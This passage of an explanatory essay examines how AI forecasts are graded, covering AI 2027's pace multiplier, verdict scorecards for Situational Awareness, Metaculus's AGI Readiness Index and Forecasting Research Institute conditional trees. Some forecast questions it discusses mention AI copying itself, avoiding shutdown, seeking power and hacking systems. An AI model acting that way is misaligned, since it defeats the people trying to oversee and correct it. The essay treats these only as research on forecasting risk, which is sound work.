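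*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check of the mid-2025 predictions, measured delay instead. It found that everything due in August had "essentially" happened by the end of September, and put progress about one month behind. Making five months of progress in six months is a pace of 0.83. The qualifier "essentially" matters because the best score on SWE-bench Verified had still not reached the predicted 85% at the end of the year.

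### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that quantitative metrics were progressing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

| Metric | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.19, by the simple formula |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |
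| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions | Same METR data | 1.04 or 0.66 |

The 65% came from sorting the predictions into categories and averaging the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. For example, if seven compute predictions had a pace of 1 and eight others, in four categories, had a pace of 0.5, the average across predictions would be 0.73 and the average across the five categories would be 0.6.

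The AI Futures Project preferred the category average because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and other metrics measure capability more directly. That argument is reasonable, but the choice of average moves the projected arrival of superintelligence by about a year. Dividing the months between the scenario's publication and an event in the story by the pace gives the adjusted time to that event. The scenario's takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 65%, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, the same range as in the grading. At 84%, it becomes 25 to 39 months, and the takeoff ends in mid-2028.

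METR's time horizon got two grades because the project had made two trajectories for it. The 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph the project shared in 2025, but that graph contained an error. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model the graph was supposed to show. A forecasting tournament would normally score what a forecaster published, mistakes included. The comparison with the model's trajectory is more useful for learning whether the reasoning behind the forecast was right.

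The project also graded the story's descriptions of the world and judged most of them on pace. It called the prediction that companies would train models to follow written rules "an easy one", because they were already doing so. The story placed the other leading companies 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain, but the project put the real gap at 0 to 2 months. Some claims could not be graded. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that alignment, meaning whether a model has the goals its developers intended, cannot yet be checked the way a benchmark score can.

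### Whether the average measures the right things

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in the real world. Newman thought the scenario's most important metric was uplift, or how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, because the takeoff depends on AI improving itself. Uplift scored only 17% in the project's own grading.

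Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that this figure was misleadingly low. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, partly because a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. But the figure came from comparing their new estimate for the present with their old estimate for early 2025. Suppose, for example, that they had originally thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and predicted a rise to 1.6, but later decided that it had started at 1.1 and reached 1.35.

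- From the revised start, uplift has risen by 0.25 out of a predicted 0.3, a pace of 0.83.
- From the original start, it has risen by 0.05, a pace of 0.17.

The AI Futures Project believed that uplift had grown significantly during 2025 and that the low grade was "arguably" unfair. But the grade does reflect a mistake. If AI was helping less than the authors had thought, the takeoff was further away than the scenario assumed, even if uplift was growing at nearly the predicted speed.

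They also answered that revenue is closely tied to real-world capability, and that the leading company's revenue had risen further above the scenario's prediction since February. Newman, who corrected two passages after the exchange, agreed that revenue was remarkably high for such a young technology. But it was also far below what the benchmark scores seemed to imply, which suggested to Newman that businesses were struggling to put AI to use.

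A harder problem for the grading is that people who expect a takeoff and people who doubt it made similar predictions for 2025. Newman thought the two views would not diverge much until AI became far more capable. Lifland thought informative evidence would appear before then, though it would take care to interpret. *AI 2027* explains that its forecasts through 2026 rely heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. Its forecasts from 2027 bend those lines upwards to account for AI accelerating its own development. A pace of exactly 1 in 2025 would therefore have shown that the extrapolations were good but left the more important claim, about acceleration, almost untested.

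### The August update

By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the choice of metrics and averaging method (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The set of predictions had also changed. The team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 because they were old, and left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It also estimated uplift separately for publicly available models and for models that companies use internally, whereas in February it had compared a single estimate with both predictions.

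Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the two results hard to compare. If five categories average 0.65 and one of them is at 0.2, removing that one raises the average to 0.76 without any change in AI. The predictions the team dropped included SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the increase was probably real. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding progress was faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. Grading the February predictions again alongside the new set would have shown how much of the increase came from each cause.

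The scenario's biggest error in August was about public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. The survey that Lifland and colleagues used to track this showed no increase, but they believed AI had become much more salient over the past year and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure.

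They may be right. Someone can worry about AI far more than they did last year and still think the cost of living is a bigger problem, and a survey that asks only for the biggest problem will miss the change. The share naming AI could stay flat for years while concern rose, then jump once AI overtook other issues. AI Digest's forecasters made a similar mistake when they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the top problem.

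However, the authors chose this measure and doubted it only after it contradicted their forecast. Their impression that salience had risen could be correct, or could come from spending their time with people who talk about AI. A second measure, such as the share of people who say they worry about AI, would have helped settle this if they had named it in 2025.

In November the estimate for the most disputed metric changed again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Three months earlier, even the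 most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed below 4%. They all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In the scenario, this happens in August 2027.

The metric that had been furthest behind in February was ahead of schedule nine months later. The estimation method had also changed, from the authors' own judgment of uplift to METR's estimate for one company. If the true value is near the bottom of METR's range, the lead would be much smaller or disappear.

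### Why a pace is not a score

Proper scoring rules grade stated probabilities, and the AI 2027 scenario gives none for its path as a whole. Its pace multiplier would be the same whether the authors had been 90% or 5% confident in that path, so the multiplier can't be used to penalize overconfidence or reward admitting doubt. Separate supplements do give probability distributions for some milestones, and anyone can score those once the milestones arrive.

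The multiplier also doesn't show whether the authors' own beliefs were accurate. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, while their medians were somewhat later. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the authors described the scenario as roughly their 80th percentile for aggressiveness. That author thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower, so they expected a pace below 1.

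Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. In the scenario, this AI arrives in March 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would arrive in about March 2028. The February grading was therefore evidence that the scenario's date was about a year too early and Lifland's median roughly two years too late.

The multiplier also assumes that reality is following the scenario's path at a different speed. To check this, the project's method has forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait, and calculate a pace only if events are "roughly on track". They then adjust the speed of the rest of the forecast to match. The method doesn't specify how many events can diverge from the scenario before it is off track. In the scenario, China's leaders begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The August update found no sign that this had happened and counted the section as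 more of a miss. A multiplier cannot show whether such an event is late or will never happen.

An organiser could score forecasts of the pace itself. Suppose that in April 2025 one forecaster had spread their belief evenly between 0.4 and 1, while another had been certain of 1. If the official result is 0.65, their CRPS penalties are 0.05 and 0.35; if it is 0.84, they are 0.08 and 0.16. The organiser would have to choose the metrics, starting values and averaging method beforehand, since those choices account for the whole difference between 0.65 and 0.84.

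### Verdicts instead of speeds

Other graders give each prediction a verdict, such as "on track" or "wrong". Two people did this in 2026 for *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024 in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027 and an AI arms race between the United States and China. Jamie Harris published an evaluation in March. A few months later, the maker of a website that grades the essay continuously published these verdicts:

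| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment grows towards a trillion dollars | On track (exceeded) |
| Open models fade, giving the United States a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open |
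| The US government starts a formal project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI research accelerates explosively in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Both graders found that AI had met the essay's benchmark predictions, but that the shocking leap Aschenbrenner described had not been felt and revenue was behind schedule. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent graders, because the second scorecard grew out of a comment on the first and reused some of its findings, and both graders relied on Claude to gather evidence.

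The two graders disagreed about the clearest miss. Harris chose revenue, because the essay had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with months to go, was not that bad. Harris agreed that the grade seemed a bit harsh and softened the wording. The second grader also thought revenue was behind but gave it no verdict. To give a verdict, a grader has to decide how large a shortfall counts as a miss. A pace multiplier would have avoided that decision by recording the size of the shortfall.

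The second grader judged the prediction about open models, which anyone can download and run, to be the clearest miss. The best open models were only three to six months behind the leading companies' models. But the most advanced models were still proprietary, so the prediction was correct if Aschenbrenner meant only those. The grader chose the broader meaning because the essay's advice to guard AI secrets depends on it, and because a careful reader in 2024 would probably have understood it that way. One reader still thought "wrong" was too strong. A grader can give a verdict on a claim like this one, which has no agreed number, but the verdict depends on how the grader reads the sentence.

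The second grader limited this freedom by announcing in advance what would change each verdict. The verdict on open models, for example, would return to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. These conditions do not determine which predictions are graded. After a reader told Harris that the essay's central claim was the arms race with China, Harris agreed that the evaluation had underemphasised it and added a section. The second grader acknowledged a similar bias toward the most concrete predictions, which are the easiest to grade, although the strategic ones may matter more.

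## The AGI Readiness Index

In January 2025 Metaculus tried to quantify how ready the world will be for AGI if it arrives in 2030, a question too vague to grade directly. Hickman (2025), in *Announcing Indexes*, explained that the platform would combine forecasts on several narrower questions into an index, a single number between −100 and 100. When the index rises, forecasters as a group have become more optimistic about 2030.

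### Questions for an oracle

Metaculus chose the questions at a November 2024 workshop at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before it did. They then made the questions more precise, debated them and shortened the list, looking for questions that did not overlap and whose answers they could not already guess. Finally, each participant distributed ten points of weight among the questions, and the workshop ended with eight questions.

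Two topics tied for the most weight. One was legislation that would make AI companies follow their responsible scaling policies (their own rules about which safeguards more capable models need), accept outside audits and be more transparent. The other was a public list of AI safety incidents. The index also includes these questions:

- **Cooperation:** Will every frontier lab, meaning every company building the most advanced models, be working with at least one other on safety research on 1 January 2030? Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 16% in June 2025.
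- **Evaluation:** Will any company release a frontier model in 2029 without an outside evaluation of its dangerous capabilities? The Metaculus crowd said 51% in June 2025.
- **Sharing the benefits:** Will there be a global arrangement for distributing the benefits of AI before 2030? Metaculus first planned to ask about a treaty, but the later question seems to accept any global "mechanism". Even so, forecasters on Metaculus gave it only a 0.5% chance in October 2025.

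The index probably also includes a question about what percentage of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. It opened on the same day as the question about evaluation. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 29.8%.

Forecasts on three of these questions have since changed considerably. The Metaculus forecast for the expert survey had risen to 40.6% by September 2025 but fell to 19.8% by June 2026. The forecast for a release without evaluation, a question the Metaculus user sandman (2025) wrote, rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% in June 2026. The forecast for cooperation rose from 7% in November 2025 to 11% in June 2026. None of the three questions can resolve before 2029.

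### From probabilities to one number

The index's author gives each question a weight. Its size shows how informative the question is compared with the others, and its sign shows whether a "yes" should raise or lower the index. A release without evaluation would be bad news, for example, so that question needs a negative weight. Hickman calls the index a weighted average. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest formula that fits this description is

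Index = 100 × Σ wᵢ(2pᵢ − 1) / Σ |wᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability of "yes" on question i, wᵢ is the question's weight, and |wᵢ| is the weight without its sign. The term 2pᵢ − 1 converts a probability of 0% to −1, 50% to 0 and 100% to 1.

Suppose an index has two questions, one about a law requiring outside audits and one about a public list of incidents. The law question has a weight of 3 and the list question has a weight of 1.

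| | Audit law | Incident list | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 70% | 20% | (3 × 40 − 1 × 60) / 4 | 15 |
| World B | 55% | 65% | (3 × 10 + 1 × 30) / 4 | 15 |

World A will probably have an audit law but no public list of incidents. World B has a slightly better than even chance of each. Both worlds have the same index because the law has three times the weight of the list, so a fall of 15 percentage points in the chance of the law cancels a rise of 45 points in the chance of the list.

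World A and World B also differ in risk, even though both have an index of 15. Once both questions resolve, this index can only be 100, 50, −50 or −100, and 15 is the probability-weighted average of those values. If the two answers are independent, the chance of ending at −100, with neither safeguard in place, is 24% in World A and 16% in World B.

### What can be scored

Metaculus scores the forecasts on each question separately. Its baseline score is a rescaled logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, complete confidence in the right answer scores 100 and a forecast of 50% scores 0. The June 2026 forecast of 11% for cooperation would score 83 if the answer is no and −218 if it is yes. Metaculus averages the score over the life of the question, so someone who works out the answer in 2026 scores higher than someone who works it out in late 2029.

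An organiser could also ask people to forecast the index's final value and score that, but mistakes on different questions can cancel out. For example, a forecaster might be sure that the first of two equally weighted questions will resolve "yes" and the second "no". If the opposite happens, the predicted and final values are both 0, so the forecast gets a perfect score even though both answers were wrong.

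No scoring rule can grade the choice of questions, the weights or the claim that the total measures readiness. Suppose the index finishes at 50, AGI arrives a few months later, and the result is a disaster. One person could say the index left out something vital, and another that the world was fairly well prepared but unlucky. The final value would not settle the argument, because it only reflects how eight questions resolved, and nobody has a separate measurement of readiness to compare it with.

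Metaculus accepted this in exchange for speed. The index was partly inspired by conditional trees, a method that chooses questions by how much their answers would change a forecast on an ultimate question. Hickman wanted to find useful questions quickly, without using that method or strictly defining the ultimate question. Authors can base their weights on a quantitative measure of a question's value, or the weights can be "completely 'vibes-based'".

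The workshop's prompt also had participants assume that AGI would arrive in 2030, but the questions about cooperation and evaluation are not conditional on its arrival. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045 might think that governments will see no need for new laws by 2030, but would act quickly if AGI were close. That person's forecasts would make the world look less ready than they believe it would be if AGI arrived in 2030, which is the scenario the index is about. Forecasts could also make the world look more ready than it would be in that scenario, if companies racing to build AGI would skip evaluations that they would otherwise have allowed.

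### The craft of composite indicators

Governments and international organisations have combined indicators in this way for decades. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines health, education and income. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published in 2008. It tells authors to start with a clear account of the concept, put the indicators on a common scale, weight and combine them, and then test whether other reasonable choices change the result.

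Putting indicators on a common scale, called normalising, is easy for yes-or-no questions because their forecasts are already probabilities. The expert survey is harder because its answer is a percentage of people, so the same forecasts can produce different contributions depending on how many satisfied experts an author considers enough. Treating the early 2025 median of 29.8% like a probability gives a contribution of −40. An author could instead ask whether more than half of the experts will be satisfied. Forecasters gave that a little under a 25% chance, which contributes about −50. Requiring nine in ten experts to be satisfied would make the contribution lower still.

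Authors must also decide whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A weighted average always allows this. A geometric mean, which the Human Development Index has used since 2010, allows it much less, because multiplying the components gives a very low one more influence. With weights of 3 and 1, World A gets 0.7^0.75 × 0.2^0.25, or 0.51, and World B gets 0.57. These become 2 and 15 on the index's scale, so the two worlds no longer tie.

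The choice of method matters a great deal for the question about sharing AI's benefits. Suppose all eight questions have equal weight and forecasters become certain of good news on the other seven. If the benefits question stays at 0.5%, a weighted average would put the index at 75, and a geometric mean would put it at 3. The average treats a global arrangement for sharing benefits as one advantage among eight, while the geometric mean treats it as close to a requirement. Someone who thinks the world could handle AGI safely without such an arrangement should prefer the average. But the same person might consider adequate alignment techniques a requirement, and an average would let good laws compensate for their absence.

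That question also no longer meets the workshop's own standard, because forecasters put it at 0.5% and would learn almost nothing from an oracle's answer. In a weighted average, it mainly subtracts a fixed amount from the index, about 12 points if all the weights are equal. The level of the index therefore depends on how ambitious the questions are. Replacing this question with one about something governments will almost certainly do would raise the index by about 25 points without making anyone better prepared.

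The index also counts a cause twice when two of its questions respond to it. The cooperation question requires *every* frontier lab to cooperate, and a release by *any* company can settle the evaluation question, so the outlook on both gets worse as more companies reach the frontier. If each company independently had a 90% chance of getting all its models evaluated, the chance that all of them did so would be 59% with five companies and 35% with ten, and the index would fall even if no existing company had become less careful.

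### Changing the weights

A simple sensitivity test is to double one weight at a time and see whether the result changes. The table does this for the questions about cooperation, evaluation and the expert survey, using the forecasts given earlier and treating the survey percentage like a probability. The totals cover only three of the questions, so they are not values of the full index, but they show how much its movements could depend on the weights.

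| Weights | First half of 2025 | Autumn 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | −37 | −42 | −63 |
| Cooperation doubled | −45 | −53 | −67 |
| Evaluation doubled | −28 | −36 | −60 |
| Expert survey doubled | −38 | −36 | −62 |

Whether the index rose or fell during 2025 depended on how its components were weighted, and reasonable people disagree about the weights. Forecasters became more pessimistic about cooperation and evaluation but more optimistic about alignment techniques. The index fell by 5 points with equal weights and rose by 2 with the expert survey's weight doubled.

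The fall between autumn 2025 and June 2026 is much more robust. It is at least 14 points in every row, although the forecast for cooperation improved slightly. All the totals are also negative, and would be under any set of weights, because each of the three questions contributed a negative number on every date.

The test does not cover errors in the forecasts. Only 25 people had answered the question about the expert survey as of early 2025, and 37 had by June 2026. With so few forecasters, the index can move noticeably when a handful change their minds.

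### Index or dashboard

A dashboard shows the same forecasts side by side without combining them. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* does this for AI in general. It lists median predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, about what AI will be able to do, what harm it might cause and how society will respond. It warns readers not to treat the specific months and years as definitive.

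The case for a dashboard is that it keeps the information people need to act. An official deciding whether to fund independent testing needs to know that forecasters see a 75% chance of a release without such testing, and can't learn that from a total of −63. Readers can also apply their own priorities instead of accepting a fixed weighting of audits against incident lists. Someone who considers alignment techniques essential, for example, can look at the expert survey first.

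However, readers of a dashboard still weigh the evidence privately, and may do so differently each time. One person may focus on the number that moved most and another on the number that confirms what they already thought. This becomes harder to avoid as the list grows. Metaculus also has a 21-question AI Diffusion Index, about how quickly society will take up AI, and a 40-question U.S. Democracy Threat Index. Few people could read 40 forecasts and reliably say whether the overall picture had improved since last month.

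An index publishes one judgment of how much each forecast matters to readiness and applies it consistently. Two people who agree on every forecast but disagree about readiness can compare their weights to find where they differ. Hickman hoped for such arguments and wrote that an index nobody objected to would be a poor one.

The dashboard is a safer basis for decisions than the index because the concept of readiness is unsettled. The index is more useful as a signal that something has changed and that the individual forecasts are worth checking. Readers can use both because Metaculus publishes the questions and weights alongside the total. If it also showed how the total would move under several other sets of weights, readers could tell when a change comes from the forecasts and when it depends on the author's priorities.

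## Conditional trees for AI risk

In the AGI Readiness Index, the author decides how much each question matters. In conditional trees, the weights come from forecasters, who estimate how much each answer would change their forecast on one question about a distant outcome, called the ultimate question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their ultimate question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

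### From interviews to questions

The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability for the ultimate question and then named events that would raise it a lot and were at least 10% likely. They usually began with events that could happen by 2030 and then moved on to 2050 and 2070.

Question writers turned the interviews into 75 questions. One interviewee had described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their own lives in some administrative domain, and the response is inadequate. The resulting question, on "administrative disempowerment", resolves "yes" if AI does any of five things in one country by 2030. These include keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election and restricting access to all or part of the internet for more than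 10% of the population for three months. The question does not require the response to be inadequate. Its wording might also cover AI age checks that kept more than a tenth of a country's people off some legal websites for three months, which seems far from what the interviewee had in mind.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question. The team then chose 13 questions for a longer survey, which allowed about 20 minutes for each. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only a few questions. On average, the experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8% and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

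### Part of a tree

Seven of the superforecasters later gave forecasts for combinations of questions, which allowed the team to build a full tree. It starts from their combined forecast at that point, a 0.94% chance of extinction, and part of it branches on two questions:

- **Pathogens:** By 2030, will a panel of experts consider it possible to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction, and will enough of them expect this to become cheap?
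- **Deaths:** By 2050, will AI kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and will the global response do little to prevent a repeat?

The forecast rises from 0.94% to 6.21% if both answers are "yes" and falls by about half if both are "no". The superforecasters gave the "yes, yes" branch only a 2.82% chance, but it accounts for 0.18 percentage points (2.82% of 6.21%), or almost a fifth, of their 0.94% forecast.

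The full tree adds questions about administrative disempowerment and whether developers will shut down an AI that seeks power. The superforecasters' estimate rises to 10.7 times its starting value if all four things happen and falls to 0.3 times if none do.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

A useful question needs an answer that would change the ultimate forecast and a reasonable chance of getting that answer. The Institute combines the two in a measure called value of information (VOI). Write U for the ultimate outcome and c for the indicator:

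VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

P(U|c) is the forecast of the ultimate outcome if the indicator occurs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability q is from an old probability p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who believes q expects to beat p by this much, on average, on the logarithmic score. VOI is therefore how much forecasters expect an answer to improve their own score on the ultimate question.

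People who are nearly certain have little left to learn, so their VOI is always small. To compare people fairly, the Institute divides VOI by the most that any answer could be worth to that person, which is the value of learning the ultimate outcome itself. That maximum is the entropy of their forecast:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy from learning an answer, and it equals VOI when both use the same logarithm base.

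Suppose a forecaster gives the ultimate outcome a 10% chance and an indicator a 20% chance. If the indicator occurs, the forecaster will raise the chance of the outcome to 30%, and if it does not, the forecaster will lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

| Situation | Chance | Ultimate forecast | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 10% | 0.469 bits |
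| Indicator occurs | 20% | 30% | 0.881 bits |
| Indicator does not occur | 80% | 5% | 0.286 bits |
| Average after the answer | | 10% | 0.405 bits |

The indicator reduces uncertainty by 0.469 − 0.405 = 0.064 bits on average, or 14%. If it occurs, the forecaster becomes less certain, because 30% is closer to an even chance than 10% is. But it is more likely not to occur, and the resulting drop in uncertainty outweighs that increase on average.

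A dramatic indicator can be much less informative. One with a 1% chance of occurring that would raise the forecast from 10% to 60% would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty.

### Which questions were most informative

The team compared its questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. In the superforecasters' ratings, tree questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' questions for the same period (p = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant.

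This table gives the average percentage of uncertainty that each group expected an answer to remove.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, with an inadequate response, by 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
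| Extinction-level pathogens feasible, by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| High AI spending, hard alignment and little political attention, by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Platform question: machine matches graduate students in an exam before 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The experts' ratings complicate the comparison with platforms. They rated only two platform questions but found the one about the exam more informative than all but two of the tree questions they saw. They also expected to learn far more from questions about 2050 and 2070 (an average of 5.9%) than from questions about 2030 (0.6%), which can be scored soonest.

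With so few participants, one person could determine a ranking. One superforecaster expected the answer to the administrative disempowerment question to remove 25% of their uncertainty, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10%. Half of their 0.1% forecast therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens.

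The same person had rated that question at only 1.8% in the one-minute survey two months earlier. Across all the 2030 questions, people's quick ratings barely predicted their careful ones (the correlation was 0.03). Ratings of the later questions were much more stable. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual tree questions and advise against putting much weight on the rankings.

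Many forecasters also struggled to give consistent conditional probabilities. For example, someone might put extinction at 1%, an indicator at 50%, and extinction given that indicator at 5%, but the last two figures imply at least a 2.5% chance of extinction. The survey software checked for this mistake and asked people to revise their answers.

### Two camps and a small crux

An informative question does not necessarily reduce disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants 31.

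Sceptical and concerned forecasters looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding by then, since AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

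Even so, the Institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants. Weeks of discussion also did little to close the gap. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants said the project's arguments were not why they had changed their forecasts.

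Most of the disagreement was about things nobody will be able to observe by 2030, such as whether very advanced AI will develop goals that lead to extinction and how well society will respond. Even if one camp forecasts 2030 more accurately, it will still be unclear how far to trust its estimate for 2100.

### Links that nobody can score yet

Anyone can score the forecasts of the 2030 indicators in 2030, but the links from each indicator to the ultimate outcome can't be scored until the ultimate question resolves. If it resolves "yes", there may be nobody left to care about the scores. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series based on the study, includes four of these links and runs until July 2100.

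Suppose two forecasters both gave an indicator a 20% chance, and it occurs, so they get the same score on it. One now puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 30%, while the other thinks the indicator is irrelevant and stays at 10%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores on extinction will be 0.09 and 0.01. But survival would be only weak evidence that the indicator was irrelevant, because the first forecaster gave survival a 70% chance and the second gave it 90%. Nobody can score their forecasts for the case where the indicator did not occur.

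A forecaster can therefore predict every branch correctly and still misjudge what the outcomes imply about AI risk. The study's experts and superforecasters disagreed about these implications. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts' estimates of extinction risk would rise to 1.5 times their original level on average, while the superforecasters' would fall to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of *aligned* AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

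Warning shots are just as hard to interpret. The experts thought administrative disempowerment would nearly double the risk. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since a scare might lead governments to take AI more seriously. The Institute's staff replied that in the adversarial collaboration, which involved many of the same people, a question about escalating warning shots had lowered the concerned group's estimates, mostly for that reason. They thought the contrast might be due to the different wording or to chance differences in who answered.

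It is possible to check whether links are consistent long before anyone can check whether they are true. The odds on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market that asks about the study's ultimate question, fail this test:

| Indicator | Extinction if it occurs | Extinction if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 45% | 13% |

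The overall chance of extinction must lie between the two figures in each row, so it is at most 13% according to the revenue question and at least 13% according to the shutdown question. Both can be right only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and developers are certain not to shut down a power-seeking AI. Apparently only two people had traded on these odds, so the mistake is weak evidence about crowds, but it shows that some errors in links can be spotted immediately.

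Researchers can also test conditional trees where the ultimate question resolves quickly, and the Institute has tried them on baseball games. Success there would show that people can judge such links in a sport with a long record of past games, which is much easier than judging them for human extinction.

### Have forecasts followed the trees?

The trees have barely begun to come due. Only one of the 75 questions is dated 2026. It resolves "yes" if at least two of three things happen:

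- Respectable journals publish at least three review articles generated entirely by AI.
- At least three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of leading mechanical engineering researchers say they could not do their current work without AI.

This question was not chosen for the longer survey, so its answer will be a poor test of the method. Four more questions are dated 2027, although the rules for two of them run until 2030.

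Some later questions could resolve "yes" early. The power-seeking question requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $5 million, after it has done something like hacking or taking over a bank account. In May 2025, the question was still open, and Manifold's market on it put the chance of a "yes" at 66%. If a company halted a test because its model had hacked into another system, forecasters could disagree about whether the company had tried to "disable" the model. A "yes" should multiply the superforecasters' extinction estimates by 2.4 on average, and the experts' by 1.4.

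Forecasts should also move before a question resolves. In the worked example, if the indicator's probability rises from 20% to 50% and the conditional probabilities stay the same, the ultimate forecast should rise from 10% to 17.5%. Testing this requires the same people to update both forecasts regularly. Forecasts from different groups cannot be substituted, because their starting estimates differ too much. For administrative disempowerment by 2030, the superforecasters had given a probability of 16% and the experts 37%. The forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was 7.9% in January 2025, and the forecast on Manifold's question of the same name was 34% in December.

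McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new forecasts once the 2030 questions resolve. This would show whether people change their minds in the way they said they would, but not whether those changes are justified. Forecasts that change for unrelated reasons could also hide the effect. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey about combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster's extinction estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, before any of the questions had come due. News about AI or the experience of thinking through the scenarios might explain these increases, which were larger than the average effect of most indicators in the study.

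### When the ultimate outcome is gradual

Extinction has a clear definition, but if the outcome that the branches ultimately lead to is a slow change, such as AI taking over government decisions, someone has to define it.

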